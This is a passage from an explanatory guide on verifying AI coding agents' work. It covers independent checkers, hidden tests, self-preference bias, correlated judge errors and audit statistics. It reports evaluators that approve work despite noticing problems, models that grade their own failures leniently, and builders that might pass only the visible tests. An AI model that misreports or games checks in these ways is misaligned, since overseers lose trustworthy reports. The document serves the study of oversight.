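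This approach can find a requirement that every attempt missed, because it starts from the subject rather than the answers. For the download feature, a second agent could get the request without the draft list and research what usually goes wrong when websites let customers download files. It would probably find the problem of guessable document numbers quickly. It would be less likely to find a rule specific to the firm, since the firm's promises to its customers aren't on the web.

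GAMUT's lists also show a way to avoid false fails when many answers are acceptable. If someone asks which dishes use an ingredient, the list requires at least two dishes from a pool of valid ones, with no penalty for naming dishes outside the pool.

Three judge models ranked 14 systems in nearly the same order using these lists, but their agreement is little evidence that the lists were complete, because all three used the same ones. People also reviewed the content, which took expertise. A general pool of annotators couldn't improve on the model's drafts, so a small team working closely with the researchers revised them.

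### Testing the samples too

Veritas generates verifiers, which are programs that return pass or fail and so amount to checklists in code. It is a harness, meaning the software that gives a model its instructions, files and tools, and it writes each verifier before seeing any attempt or reference solution. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas* (a different group from the one behind RubricBench), needed trustworthy verdicts to compare its verifiers with, so they first tested the benchmarks' official verifiers on work of known quality. Their kinds of test work carry over well to a small job. For the download feature they might be:

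| Kind of sample | Example | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched work | The application before the agent started | Incomplete |
| Reference | A version that someone has tried from several accounts | Complete |
| Harmless variant | The same version with a "Save a copy" link | Complete |
| Near miss | Ownership checked for clicks but not for typed addresses | Incomplete |
| Damaged output | Word files lose their last page | Incomplete |

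The first row takes no effort, and it catches some surprisingly bad lists. On 23 of 146 customer-service tasks in one benchmark, the official verifier gave full marks to an agent that did nothing. On another 33, it rejected that agent but accepted at least one near miss, and on average it caught only 53% of a task's near misses.

The generated verifiers tended to err in the other direction, by rejecting correct work. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, those from Veritas rejected 97% of the untouched samples and 89% of the damaged ones that the official tests also rejected, but they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. A firm that tested such a list only on bad work would not discover how often it rejects good work.

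Veritas's additions include nine short principles for writing checks, such as judging outcomes instead of methods and making each check as loose as possible while still distinguishing correct work from incorrect. Without these principles, the model wrote more checks on the customer-service tasks and rejected more correct work. Its agreement with the official verdicts fell from 0.79 to 0.25, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

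Another part describes the evidence the verifier will have and instructs the model to declare a requirement unchecked if none of that evidence could show whether it was met. In a task about locating damage in a metal plate, the starting files included a placeholder program that always answered "the centre". A verifier written without Veritas's additions checked only that the answer was a point on the plate, so the placeholder passed. The Veritas verifier simulated damage at three known points and compared the program's answers with those points, and the placeholder failed.

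Good agreement with official verdicts on one benchmark does not guarantee that a list, or the method that produced it, will do as well on other work. When every harness used the same model, Veritas's verifiers agreed with the official verdicts better than those of seven other harnesses on all four benchmarks scored by programs. But with GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, OpenAI's harness did better than Veritas on all three benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues could compare. One of the seven other harnesses ranked first among the seven on one benchmark and last on another.

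The researchers also tested their samples by deleting one check from an official verifier and seeing whether any sample's verdict changed. If none did, the samples couldn't show whether that check worked. The firm can try this on its repaired list of seven criteria. Deleting criterion 6 doesn't change the verdicts on attempts A to D, so the set needs a fifth attempt that sends files to visitors who have not signed in.

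## Choose who checks and what they may see

A checklist that gives the right verdict on every sample can still produce false passes if the builder applies it to its own work. For example, an agent that wrongly took "user" to mean the customer company when writing the code will read the criterion the same way when checking it. The usual remedy is to give the checklist to a separate checker, but how much that helps depends on what the checker shares with the builder.

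### Three kinds of independence

The engineering association IEEE (2005) distinguished three kinds of independence for checkers in the 2004 edition of IEEE Std 1012, its standard for verifying and validating software. Technical independence means that the checkers did not develop the software and form their own understanding of the problem. Managerial independence means that the checkers choose what to test, how and when, and can report problems without the developers' approval. Financial independence means that the developers do not control the checkers' budget, so the developers can't end an investigation by cutting its funds. IEEE (2025) has since published a newer edition.

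Sion and April adapt the three kinds of independence to agents. They divide technical independence into independence of context and of model, and they consider the checker's incentives instead of who controls the budget.

| Kind | What it asks for | A breach in the download example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical (context) | The checker has not seen the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests | The builder's notes tell the checker that "user" means the customer company |
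| Technical (model) | A different model does the checking | Both sessions run one model, which misreads "user" both times |
| Managerial | The builder's own loop does not start, configure or stop the checker | The builder writes the checker's instructions and starts a new checker whenever one objects |
| Incentive | The checker's goal is not tied to the builder's success | The checker's instructions are to get the feature released tonight |

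Managerial independence is easy to lose without noticing. Many coding tools let a builder start a second agent to review its work. That reviewer may start without the builder's conversation, but the builder still tells it what to look for and passes on its result.

Large software projects have a similar arrangement. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, part of a 1993 review of NASA's Space Shuttle software, describes "embedded" checkers who report to the same managers as the developers and share their checklists. It says these checkers "can only barely be thought of as independent". Under NASA's *SWE-141*, a rule for the agency's most critical projects, someone outside the project funds and manages the independent checking.

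However, the National Academies report that, in the US Air Force's experience, findings took longer to reach developers when the checkers were further removed from daily work. Agents can exchange findings in seconds, so the firm has less reason to embed the checker with the builder. Instead, a small program outside the builder's session can start the checker with fixed instructions and send the verdict straight to whoever will accept the work.

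### Send the builder the failure, not the test or the fix

Suppose the checker finds that Ana can open Ben's contract by editing a web address. Under Sion and April's rules, it sends the builder a counterexample: the request Ana made, what the application did, and the guarantee this violated. It does not send the test's code or suggest a repair. The builder changes the program, and the checker reruns all its tests. After a fixed number of rounds, the loop stops and the checker reports any guarantee that the program still violates.

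Hiding the tests from the builder keeps it from working just to pass them. If it could read the tests, it might block only the accounts and document numbers they use. A builder could also block only the case in the counterexample, but the checker would still have other cases to try.

The builder needs the criteria. The firm can't expect it to guess that customers must not see one another's documents, and loses nothing by saying so. But the firm doesn't reveal which accounts, addresses and files the checker will use.

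A checker that repairs the code becomes a second builder. It now has an incentive to pass the code, and it is likely to test the cases it considered while writing the repair. Suppose it adds an ownership check to the download page but overlooks that customers can also download a whole folder. Its tests will probably miss folder downloads too. If letting the checker make a repair is quicker, someone else should check the result.

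The builder also needs a way to dispute a counterexample, because checkers make mistakes too.

### An experiment with 46 seeded faults

Sion and April tested this arrangement on three small web services, each with ten written requirements. They wrote the one that handled documents and payments themselves. They had models from two other companies write the other two, for booking rooms and lending equipment, to avoid choosing only faults that suited their theory. The three services had 46 seeded faults, each a small change to a correct program that the visible tests did not catch.

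Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service and wrote its own tests. A separate checker then wrote tests in a fresh context, first from the specification alone and then with access to the code. It could also add tests after seeing mutants that its first tests had missed. The checker was the same Claude model in one condition and GPT-5.5 in another. The researchers preregistered their two main hypotheses and ran everything five times.

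| Who wrote the tests | Documents and payments | Room booking | Equipment loans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% |
| Same model, fresh context | 92.9% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
| Another provider's model, fresh context | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% |

For each fault, the researchers compared how often two sets of tests caught it over the five runs. The fresh-context Claude checker's tests caught 11 faults more often than the builder's and 1 less often, with 34 ties. A sign test, which calculates how likely a split this uneven would be if neither side were better, gave a corrected p-value of 0.006. The Claude checker's tests also caught 13 faults more often than the GPT checker's and none less often, with 33 ties (p = 0.0005).

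The builder had usually handled the difficult behaviour correctly but had not tested it. In the documents service, for example, the code that stops a retried payment from going through twice had to belong to the user rather than to one login session. The builder's tests never caught the fault of tying the code to a session, or a similar one, while the fresh-context checker caught them in 6 of 10 chances.

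The fresh context may not be the only reason the checker did well, because the checker also used about 126,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) on top of the builder's work and got feedback from the mutants. Still, a version that worked from the specification alone, at about half the cost, caught 90.6% of the faults. In the full version, tests written before the checker saw the code caught 27 cases that its later tests missed, while the later tests caught 7 that the earlier ones missed. Both sets caught another 186. It therefore makes sense to show the checker the specification before the code.

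The comparison between providers used only one pair of models, and the GPT checker used fewer tokens, so the comparison can't separate the effect of changing provider from differences in ability or token use. It does show that a different company's model is not always a better checker.

### When the checks themselves were wrong

The program that ran the tests could not run a common kind of test that repeats one check with several inputs, so it reported each of these as a failure, even on the correct reference program. This defect accounted for 282 of the 323 checker tests that had seemed wrong. Only 0.7% to 2.3% of the checkers' tests, depending on the condition, were actually wrong. When Sion and April rescored the results with the missing tests included, the fresh-context checker beat the builder by 11 faults to 0 and the GPT checker by 10 to 0.

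One of the builders correctly replied that the failures occurred because the checker's tests were called without their inputs, and it left its correct program unchanged. A builder that had to satisfy every complaint might have damaged the program.

The builder's final program was correct in all 15 runs, so every refusal to release one was a false fail. Under a strict rule that blocked a program if any test failed, the same-model checker would have blocked 14 of the 15 programs and the GPT checker would have blocked 4. Repairing the defect lowered these numbers to 8 and 0.

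Under 1% of the tests were wrong, but they caused eight false fails because the rule blocks a program if even one test fails. With 100 tests, each with an independent 0.7% chance of being wrong, the rule would block about half of all correct programs. Some of the wrong tests in the study required the service to accept passwords containing characters it could not encode, although the specification didn't say whether it should. Someone therefore needs to look at disputed failures before sending the work back.

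The builder never delivered a faulty program, so the study can't show how often such a gate stops real errors. It shows only that the checker's tests caught more of the faults that people and models planted.

### How much a fresh session helps

A smaller study suggests that starting a new session helps less on its own. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors across 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts). Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed each piece three times in each of four ways.

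| How the model reviewed the work | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Fresh session, with only the work | 28.6% |
| One review in the original session | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, with the work and the original prompt | 23.8% |
| A second review in the original session | 21.7% |

The fresh session given only the work clearly did better than a second review in the original session, so asking the builder to "check again" looks like a poor use of a second review. The fresh session's lead over the other two methods could be chance. Each of the four methods found less than 30% of the planted errors.

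Despite these results, the checker still needs to see the request. Song's reviewers were looking for any errors they could find, but someone checking a download feature has to know what the firm asked for. Showing the checker the original conversation is more likely to cause trouble. Song cites research by Tsui in which 14 models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when the errors seemed to come from someone else.

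Song's study also lacked the reviewers' original output, because the session that managed the reviews had only copied their findings into result files. In one run, 92% of the descriptions appeared word for word in the program that wrote those files, so Song could not confirm that they came from the reviews and excluded the run. With that run included, the fresh session would have beaten all three alternatives by a statistically significant margin. A firm that relies on an agent's review should ask for the checker's original output instead of another agent's account of it.

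### Anthropic's evaluator

In March 2026, Anthropic described the system whose agents agreed on what "done" meant before each sprint of work. Besides the planner and the builder, it had a separate evaluator that clicked through the running application's pages and checked what ended up in the database. Each of the evaluator's broader grading criteria had a minimum score, and the sprint failed if any score fell below its minimum.

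A single agent, given a one-sentence request for a video game maker, produced something that looked right, but the characters did not respond to the controls. The three-agent system produced a playable game at more than 20 times the cost. That system also had the planner's detailed specification, so the evaluator was not the only difference.

In early runs, the evaluator was a poor tester. It found real problems but dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. It also tried the obvious cases and skipped the unusual ones. The author read its logs for verdicts they disagreed with and revised its instructions. The grading seemed reasonable only after several rounds of this. Even then, the evaluator missed faults in parts of the application that it had not explored thoroughly.

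Using a separate evaluator made this tuning possible, because it was far easier to make that evaluator sceptical than to make a builder critical of its own work. As another safeguard, the evaluator could record only whether each criterion is met, and a fixed rule or a person could then decide whether to accept the work. This would prevent the evaluator from noticing a problem and accepting the work anyway.

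The author thinks an evaluator is worth its cost when the current model can't reliably do a task alone. With Claude Opus 4.5, the evaluator found significant problems throughout the work. With Opus 4.6, many tasks no longer needed the evaluator, but it still helped on the hardest parts. When Opus 4.6 built a music program, for instance, the evaluator found a recording button that switched on and off but captured no sound.

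That is a sensible rule for improving an application, but someone deciding whether to accept work should also consider how much harm a mistake would do. Current models can easily write an ownership check and will usually include one, but the firm may still want a separate checker for that one requirement, because a single omission would expose its customers' contracts.

### Models are lenient with their own work

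The evaluator's leniency fits a wider pattern called self-preference, in which a model rates its own output higher than the output deserves. This is hard to measure, partly because a good model may give itself high marks for work that really is good. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compared models' scores for their own answers with trusted reference judgements. It still found self-preference, though larger models tended to show less of it.

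One might expect a checklist of plain, factual items to prevent the problem. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with criteria that a program could settle, such as "no commas" or whether code passes a particular test. They looked only at items that the work had failed, and calculated a ratio for each of 12 judge models:

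self-preference ratio = share of its own failed items that the judge ticks ÷ share of unrelated models' failed items that it ticks

A judge that wrongly passes 15% of its own failed items and 10% of other models' failed items has a ratio of 1.5. On coding problems, most of the judges had ratios clearly above 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.8, and GPT-5's was 20. On simple writing instructions, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two of those ratios were above 1 by more than chance could explain.

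GPT-5 had this ratio even though it was the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A judge can make few mistakes and still make most of them in its own favour. Strong models' errors may also be harder to see, but when Pombal and colleagues compared work of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in all but the easiest group, where it was zero.

Hiding the author's name does little to reduce a model's bias toward its own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compared how models ranked their own answers with how outside models ranked them, and found that concealing which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias. Judges also favoured answers from other models in their own family by about as much as their own, so using another model from the same family as the judge may not help either.

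These findings seem to conflict with the 46-fault experiment, where the checker that shared the builder's model did best. The checkers' methods may explain the difference. Pombal and colleagues' judges gave a verdict on finished work, so they could be lenient. Sion and April's checker wrote many of its tests before it saw the code, and a program then ran them. If a program can test a criterion, the firm should use one instead of asking a model for its opinion.

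### Why two checkers are not twice as good

A second checker can catch wrong work that the first misses. Suppose each misses 40% of wrong work, and the firm rejects anything that either rejects. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss 16% of wrong work (0.4 × 0.4).

But checkers often find the same work difficult. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula that takes this into account. Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 when they are unrelated and, for equally accurate checkers, 1 when they always coincide:

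share that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two checkers each miss 40% of problems and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the share that both miss is 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24, or 28%. Adding the second checker reduces misses from 40% to 28%, rather than to the 16% expected if their misses were independent.

A shared misreading is worse because it sets a minimum miss rate that adding checkers cannot lower. Suppose every model reads "user" as the customer company, and this misreading causes 10% of the wrong work. Each checker misses all of that work and, independently of the others, a third of the rest, so its total miss rate is again 40%.

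| Number of checkers | All miss it, if every mistake is independent | All miss it, with the shared misreading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 20% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 13.3% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 10.4% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 10.0% |

The correlation between any two checkers in the last column is only about 0.17, so checkers can share a serious blind spot even when their correlation is fairly low. Adding checkers also causes more false fails. If each wrongly rejects 5% of correct work, five independent checkers will together reject about 23% of it.

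### How often models make the same mistakes

Real models' errors overlap a great deal. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, then compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. A formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent votes that would be worth as much:

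effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

With a correlation of 0.39, the nine judges count as 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges at that correlation could not raise the figure above about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model, and on two other sets of questions the best model beat the panel. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

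In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, so the majority often outvoted a model that was right. A checker that objects to a download feature can therefore do more than vote, by supplying a counterexample for someone to try. If the test shows that one customer can open another's contract, the objection is correct, however many checkers approved the code.

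Using models from different companies reduces the overlap, but not by much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed more on wrong answers when they had the same developer or design, and also when they were more accurate. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes may be the same.

Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of checkers drawn from 15 open models that judged whether statements were true. They used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so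 which two models were paired mattered far more than whether they came from different families.

The formula shows why accuracy usually matters more than low correlation. If two checkers each miss 40% of wrong work, lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both miss from 24.6% to 22.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but improving both checkers so that each misses 30% reduces that share to 16.6%. The firm should therefore prefer a checker that does well on work of known quality, whichever company made it. The models in this study answered quickly without reasoning first, so their rates don't apply directly to agents that investigate and run tests.

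### Dealing with the shared cause

A panel can still help someone who doesn't know which checker is best. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which programmers separately wrote versions of the same missile-defence program, and the versions often failed on the same inputs. The new experiment used 48 versions written by agents with various models, tools and programming languages. In a million random tests, two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 if their failures had been independent. Yet the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 when three versions voted. Those figures compare voting with the average version, whereas Kohli compared the panel with its best member.

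Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to especially difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, which all the models had worked from. In the download example, stating once whether "user" means the employee or the company would cost the firm much less than paying for several checkers that make the same guess.

The firm can find some shared errors by asking checkers the same question in opposite forms. In separate sessions, it could ask each checker whether "every way of downloading a file checks who owns it" and whether "at least one way of downloading a file does not". Exactly one of these statements is true, so if two checkers accept both, the firm knows they share an error even if it doesn't know which statement is true. Gorbett and colleagues use this method to measure shared error, but it misses checkers that consistently accept the false statement and reject the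 true one.

### What the builder and checker may see

For the download feature, the firm could divide access like this:

| Material | Builder | Checker |
|---|---|---|
| The request, the firm's answers and the frozen checklist | Reads | Reads before anything else |
| The builder's conversation, reasoning and tests | Has them | Does not see them |
| The code and the running application | Writes and changes them | Runs and reads them after drafting its tests, but cannot change them |
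| The checker's tests | Does not see them | Writes them and keeps the first set unchanged |
| Counterexamples | Receives them and may dispute them | Sends them |
| The checker's original output | Does not see it | Sends it to the person accepting the work |

The firm should enforce these limits through file permissions where it can. The checker also needs the test accounts that the ownership rules call for, which cover two different customers and include two colleagues at one of them.

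## Measure how often a completed list is wrong

An independent checker will still pass some wrong work, so the firm needs to know what share of the work with a completed checklist is wrong. That depends partly on the false-pass rate from the firm's tests on known pieces, which is the share of wrong work that passes. It also depends on how much of the builder's work was wrong before anyone checked it.

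### Ten agents against an official verdict

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured both figures for agents that work through a command line. Ten models each attempted the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 three times. Each task has an official program that checks whether the result is right.

An agent's final result doesn't show how good its checks were, because agents repair many of the errors they find. The researchers therefore went back to the first complete solution in each run:

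1. Three language models read the log and marked the earliest point at which the agent had a full solution it could have submitted.
2. The same models recorded whether the agent then checked this solution, and whether its first round of checks exposed an error, found none or gave no usable result. They did not see the official verdict.
3. The researchers replayed the agent's commands in a fresh environment up to that point and ran the official program on the result.

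| Measure | Average of the ten models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Complete solutions that the agent checked | 99.53% | 98.1% to 100% |
| Wrong solutions in which its checks exposed an error | 61.43% | 48.9% to 71.5% |
| Right solutions that passed its checks | 90.25% | 86.8% to 93.1% |
| Solutions passing its checks that were right | 51.52% | 29.8% to 67.3% |

Nearly half of the solutions that passed the agents' own checks were wrong. The checks were still worth running, since only 32% of first complete solutions were right. When a check flagged an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time. Agents repaired about half of the errors they found, and 57% of their final results were right.

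These figures don't apply directly to a ticked checklist. They describe first attempts before any repair, and even a narrow check, such as confirming that an output file existed, could count as a pass. An agent working through a good frozen list would probably do better. All ten models ran in the same simple set-up, Terminus-2, which doesn't tell agents to verify their work. Three language models assigned the labels, and each matched 77% to 87% of the labels on 20 runs that people had reviewed. A majority vote among the three settled most disagreements.

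### The chance that passed work is right

Bayes' rule combines the checker's error rates with the builder's record. Here, the true-pass rate is the share of right work that passes:

share of passed work that is right = (true-pass rate × share right beforehand) ÷ (true-pass rate × share right beforehand + false-pass rate × share wrong beforehand)

In the terminal-agent study, the true-pass rate was 90.25%. The false-pass rate was about 38.57%, which is what remains after subtracting the 61.43% of wrong solutions that the checks caught. (This treats checks with no usable result as negligible, since they made up less than 1% of the total.) For 1,000 pieces of work, those rates give:

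| Right beforehand | Right work that passes | Wrong work that passes | Share of passed work that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 271 | 270 | 50% |
| 500 | 451 | 193 | 70% |
| 900 | 812 | 39 | 95% |

Every row uses the same checker and list, so a pass multiplies the odds that the work is right by 90.25 ÷ 38.57, or about 2.3, whoever built it. Odds of 3 to 7 become about even, and odds of 9 to 1 become 21 to 1. Work with a completed list is therefore more likely to be right when its builder is usually right, because that builder produces less wrong work for the checker to pass by mistake.

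How often the builder is right can matter more than how well its checks catch errors. Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest model in the study, caught 70% of its wrong solutions, while GPT-5.5 caught only 50% of its own. Yet 64% of the solutions that GPT-5.5 passed were right, compared with 30% for Qwen3.5-9B, because GPT-5.5 started with 49% of its solutions right and Qwen3.5-9B with 12%. The four most accurate models caught smaller shares of their errors than the other six, perhaps because strong models' errors are harder to spot.

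A failed check is also weaker evidence of an error when the builder is better. At the rates above, 94% of failed work is wrong when the builder is right 30% of the time, but only 41% is wrong when the builder is right 90% of the time.

A firm with a weak builder needs a much stricter checker. If only 30% of the work is right before checking, the false-pass rate would have to fall to about 2%, with the true-pass rate unchanged, for 95% of passed work to be right. RubricCraft's lists passed 29.5% of wrong workbooks.

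The estimate of how much work is correct before the checklist is applied should come from past audits of the same builder on similar jobs. A benchmark score is a poor substitute. METR warns against assuming that a model that scores 60% on SWE-bench Verified would resolve 60% of real issues.

### Correcting a reported completion rate

Suppose the firm's agents report 60% of their jobs complete. That figure mixes right work that passed with wrong work that passed:

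reported rate = true-pass rate × true rate + false-pass rate × (1 − true rate)

Here, the true rate is the share of all the jobs that are right. Solving for it gives:

true rate = (reported rate − false-pass rate) ÷ (true-pass rate − false-pass rate)

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula for medical tests, where it corrects the share of people who test positive. With the terminal agents' rates, the formula gives (60 − 38.57) ÷ (90.25 − 38.57), so about 41% of the jobs are right. Out of every 100 jobs, the agents report 60 complete, of which 37 are right and 23 are wrong. The other four right jobs are among the 40 not reported complete.

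The reported rate can also be too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that raw pass rates overstate how well weak builders do and understate how well strong ones do. At the rates used here, the two kinds of error cancel when about 80% of the work is right. The agents would then report almost exactly the true rate, even though about one in ten of the jobs they marked complete would be wrong.

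### When the correction fails

If right and wrong work pass equally often, the formula divides by zero, and the reported rate is the same however much of the work is wrong. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a similar case in an agent that takes food and drink orders by chat. Its automatic gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, but a human review of the same 100 confirmed 23 defects. The gate could fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a hard-coded rule, so no formula can recover the true defect rate from its results.

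The formula can also give an impossible result. If the agents had reported only 30% of jobs complete, it would put the true rate at −17%. A result below 0% or above 100% means that the error rates don't apply to the work being measured, or that one of the figures comes from too small a sample.

Measuring a checker's error rate on a small sample can leave the corrected figure very uncertain. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 5.3% of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV on a rapid test, and correcting for the test's errors lowered this to 2.4%. The standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. The test's false-positive rate came from only 32 women without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. If two had, the corrected figure would have been below zero.

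Reusing error rates measured on different work can also cause problems. Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works when the share of right work changes, provided the checker's two rates stay the same. If they do, a firm could measure a checker once and reuse the rates for every builder. But in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a case in which reusing them was worse than making no correction.

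Fiedler compared two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge model's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with the same true-pass and false-pass rates (how often the judge passes right and wrong answers) put it 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma 3, where the two rates differed by only 9 points, than for Qwen 2.5, where they differed by 38. Measuring the rates separately for each model gave an interval that included the true difference, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead.

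The formula divides by the gap between the two rates, so a small gap magnifies every error in the other figures. Fiedler recommends reporting both rates and the gap, with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when the gap is small.

### Auditing completed work

Estimating the checker's error rates requires work that people have judged, and often a lot of it. In one example from Lee and colleagues, narrowing the confidence interval to 10 percentage points takes about 200 human-judged pieces, no matter how many the model judges. If the firm mainly wants to know how often its completed lists are wrong, it can have people judge a random sample of the completed work instead of using the formula.

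1. List every job reported complete in the period, decide how many to audit, and draw that many at random. Every job needs a chance of selection, including small ones and those that nobody has complained about.
2. Give the auditor the request, the firm's later answers and the work, but not the checklist or the ticks. The auditor decides whether the work satisfies the request.
3. Then show the auditor the checklist. For each piece of wrong work, the auditor records why it passed.
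4. Count a job as a failure if nobody can audit it, for example because the agent's test environment no longer exists. Australia's auditing standards board, the AUASB, has a similar rule for financial audits.

Complaints can't replace the random draw. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes user feedback as sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems. In the download example, a customer who can open other people's contracts may never notice, or may notice and not report it.

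Hiding the list at first keeps the auditor from repeating the checker's work. In the audit for OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, five engineers examined each benchmark task and similarly formed their own view before reading the results of an automated review. They found tests that covered too little of the request in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agent-assisted review found them in 4.1%. Such tests let incomplete work pass, so an audit done mainly by agents could miss many of the faults that matter most here.

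Both of OpenAI's reviews looked only at tasks that an automatic filter had flagged. This finds faults efficiently but leaves the fault rate among the other tasks unknown. A firm that audits only suspicious jobs will have the same problem.

### Recording why wrong work passed

An audit that produces only a percentage doesn't tell the firm what to repair. For the download feature, the causes might be:

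| Cause | Example | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| A criterion was missing | Nothing on the list covered other customers' documents | The list |
| A criterion tested the wrong thing | "The address contains a random code" stood in for access control | The wording, after asking the firm |
| The checker misapplied a criterion | It tried only a PDF and ticked "every file type" | The checker's instructions or tests |
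| The verdict had no effect | The checker noted the leak, but the gate let the work through | The rule that turns verdicts into a decision |

The last cause is easy to mistake for the first. The ordering agent's judge model scored each conversation on intent, brand voice and personalization. Half of the 30 recurring problems that people had confirmed, including all those involving the cart's contents, fit none of these headings. Yet the model often flagged problems anyway, writing 125 notes about suspected bugs in a set of 220 conversations. It put 113 of the 114 notes about order confirmation or the cart under "brand voice". None of the notes could affect the gate, so adding headings would have achieved little unless someone also connected the scores to the decision.

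Auditors also miss defects, so an audit by one person will usually give too low a failure rate. Two people separately labelled 80 of the ordering agent's conversations and disagreed on eight. In seven of these, one of them had overlooked a real defect.

### How many audits are enough

A clean audit doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If n randomly chosen jobs contain no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is:

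upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

At a true failure rate above this bound, a sample of that size would come back clean less than 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by n gives nearly the same answer. The table also shows the bound when the sample contains one failure:

| Jobs audited | Upper bound with no failures | Upper bound with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

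So even after 30 clean audits, almost one job in ten could still be wrong. The bounds hold only if the auditor catches every failure. If the auditor catches only 80% of them, the bound after 30 clean audits rises from 9.5% to about 12%.

The right number depends on how much harm a failure would do. The PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, told them in an earlier version of its audit sampling rules to consider the failure rate they could tolerate, the rate they expected and how much risk of being wrong they would accept. A firm might tolerate one bad job in ten among minor text changes, but not among changes to who can open customers' files.

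It therefore makes sense to audit high-risk work more heavily, as long as the firm keeps the groups separate when it calculates the overall rate. Suppose its agents complete 400 jobs in a year, and 40 of them affect access to documents. The firm audits 20 jobs from each group, chosen at random:

| Group | Completed | Audited | Wrong | Estimated number wrong in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affects access to documents | 40 | 20 | 4 | 8 |
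| Everything else | 360 | 20 | 1 | 18 |

Five of the 40 audited jobs were wrong, or 12.5%, but that overstates the overall rate because half the sample came from the riskiest tenth of the work. Weighting each group by its size gives an estimated 26 wrong jobs out of 400, or 6.5%. The estimate for the larger group is rough because it is based on a single failure, but the firm already has enough evidence to justify auditing all the remaining access jobs.

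### When to measure again

An error rate applies only to the combination of builder, checker, list and kind of task it was measured for. In the terminal-agent study, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B passed 87% of its right solutions and 28% of its wrong ones. Suppose a firm had measured those rates and then switched to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which passed about 68% of its own first solutions. Correcting that figure with the old rates would give an estimate of 66% right, but the official program accepted only 41%. The estimate is too high mainly because DeepSeek-V4-Flash, though the better builder, passed 51% of its wrong solutions.

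A new kind of task can matter as much. In Fiedler's study, the same judge model assessed the same builder's answers in two subjects. The gap between its true-pass and false-pass rates was 40 points in mathematics and 9 in biology. A firm whose agents have been building web pages should not apply the rates from that work when the agents start doing its accounts.

A changed list needs a new measurement even if the change looks small. The firm can't update its earlier audit results by crossing out the errors a new criterion would have caught, because that criterion may also fail correct work.

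If only the checker or the list has changed, the firm can test the new version on work that auditors have already judged, with no further human labelling. It should leave out the pieces that prompted the change. If the builder or the kind of task has changed, the old pieces no longer represent incoming work, and the firm has to audit new ones. Anthropic recommends running automated tests after every change to an agent and every model upgrade, and reading a sample of agents' logs each week. The weekly reading can also reveal a gradual shift in what users ask for, which no one would record as a change.

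## Who checks the checker, and where checking can stop

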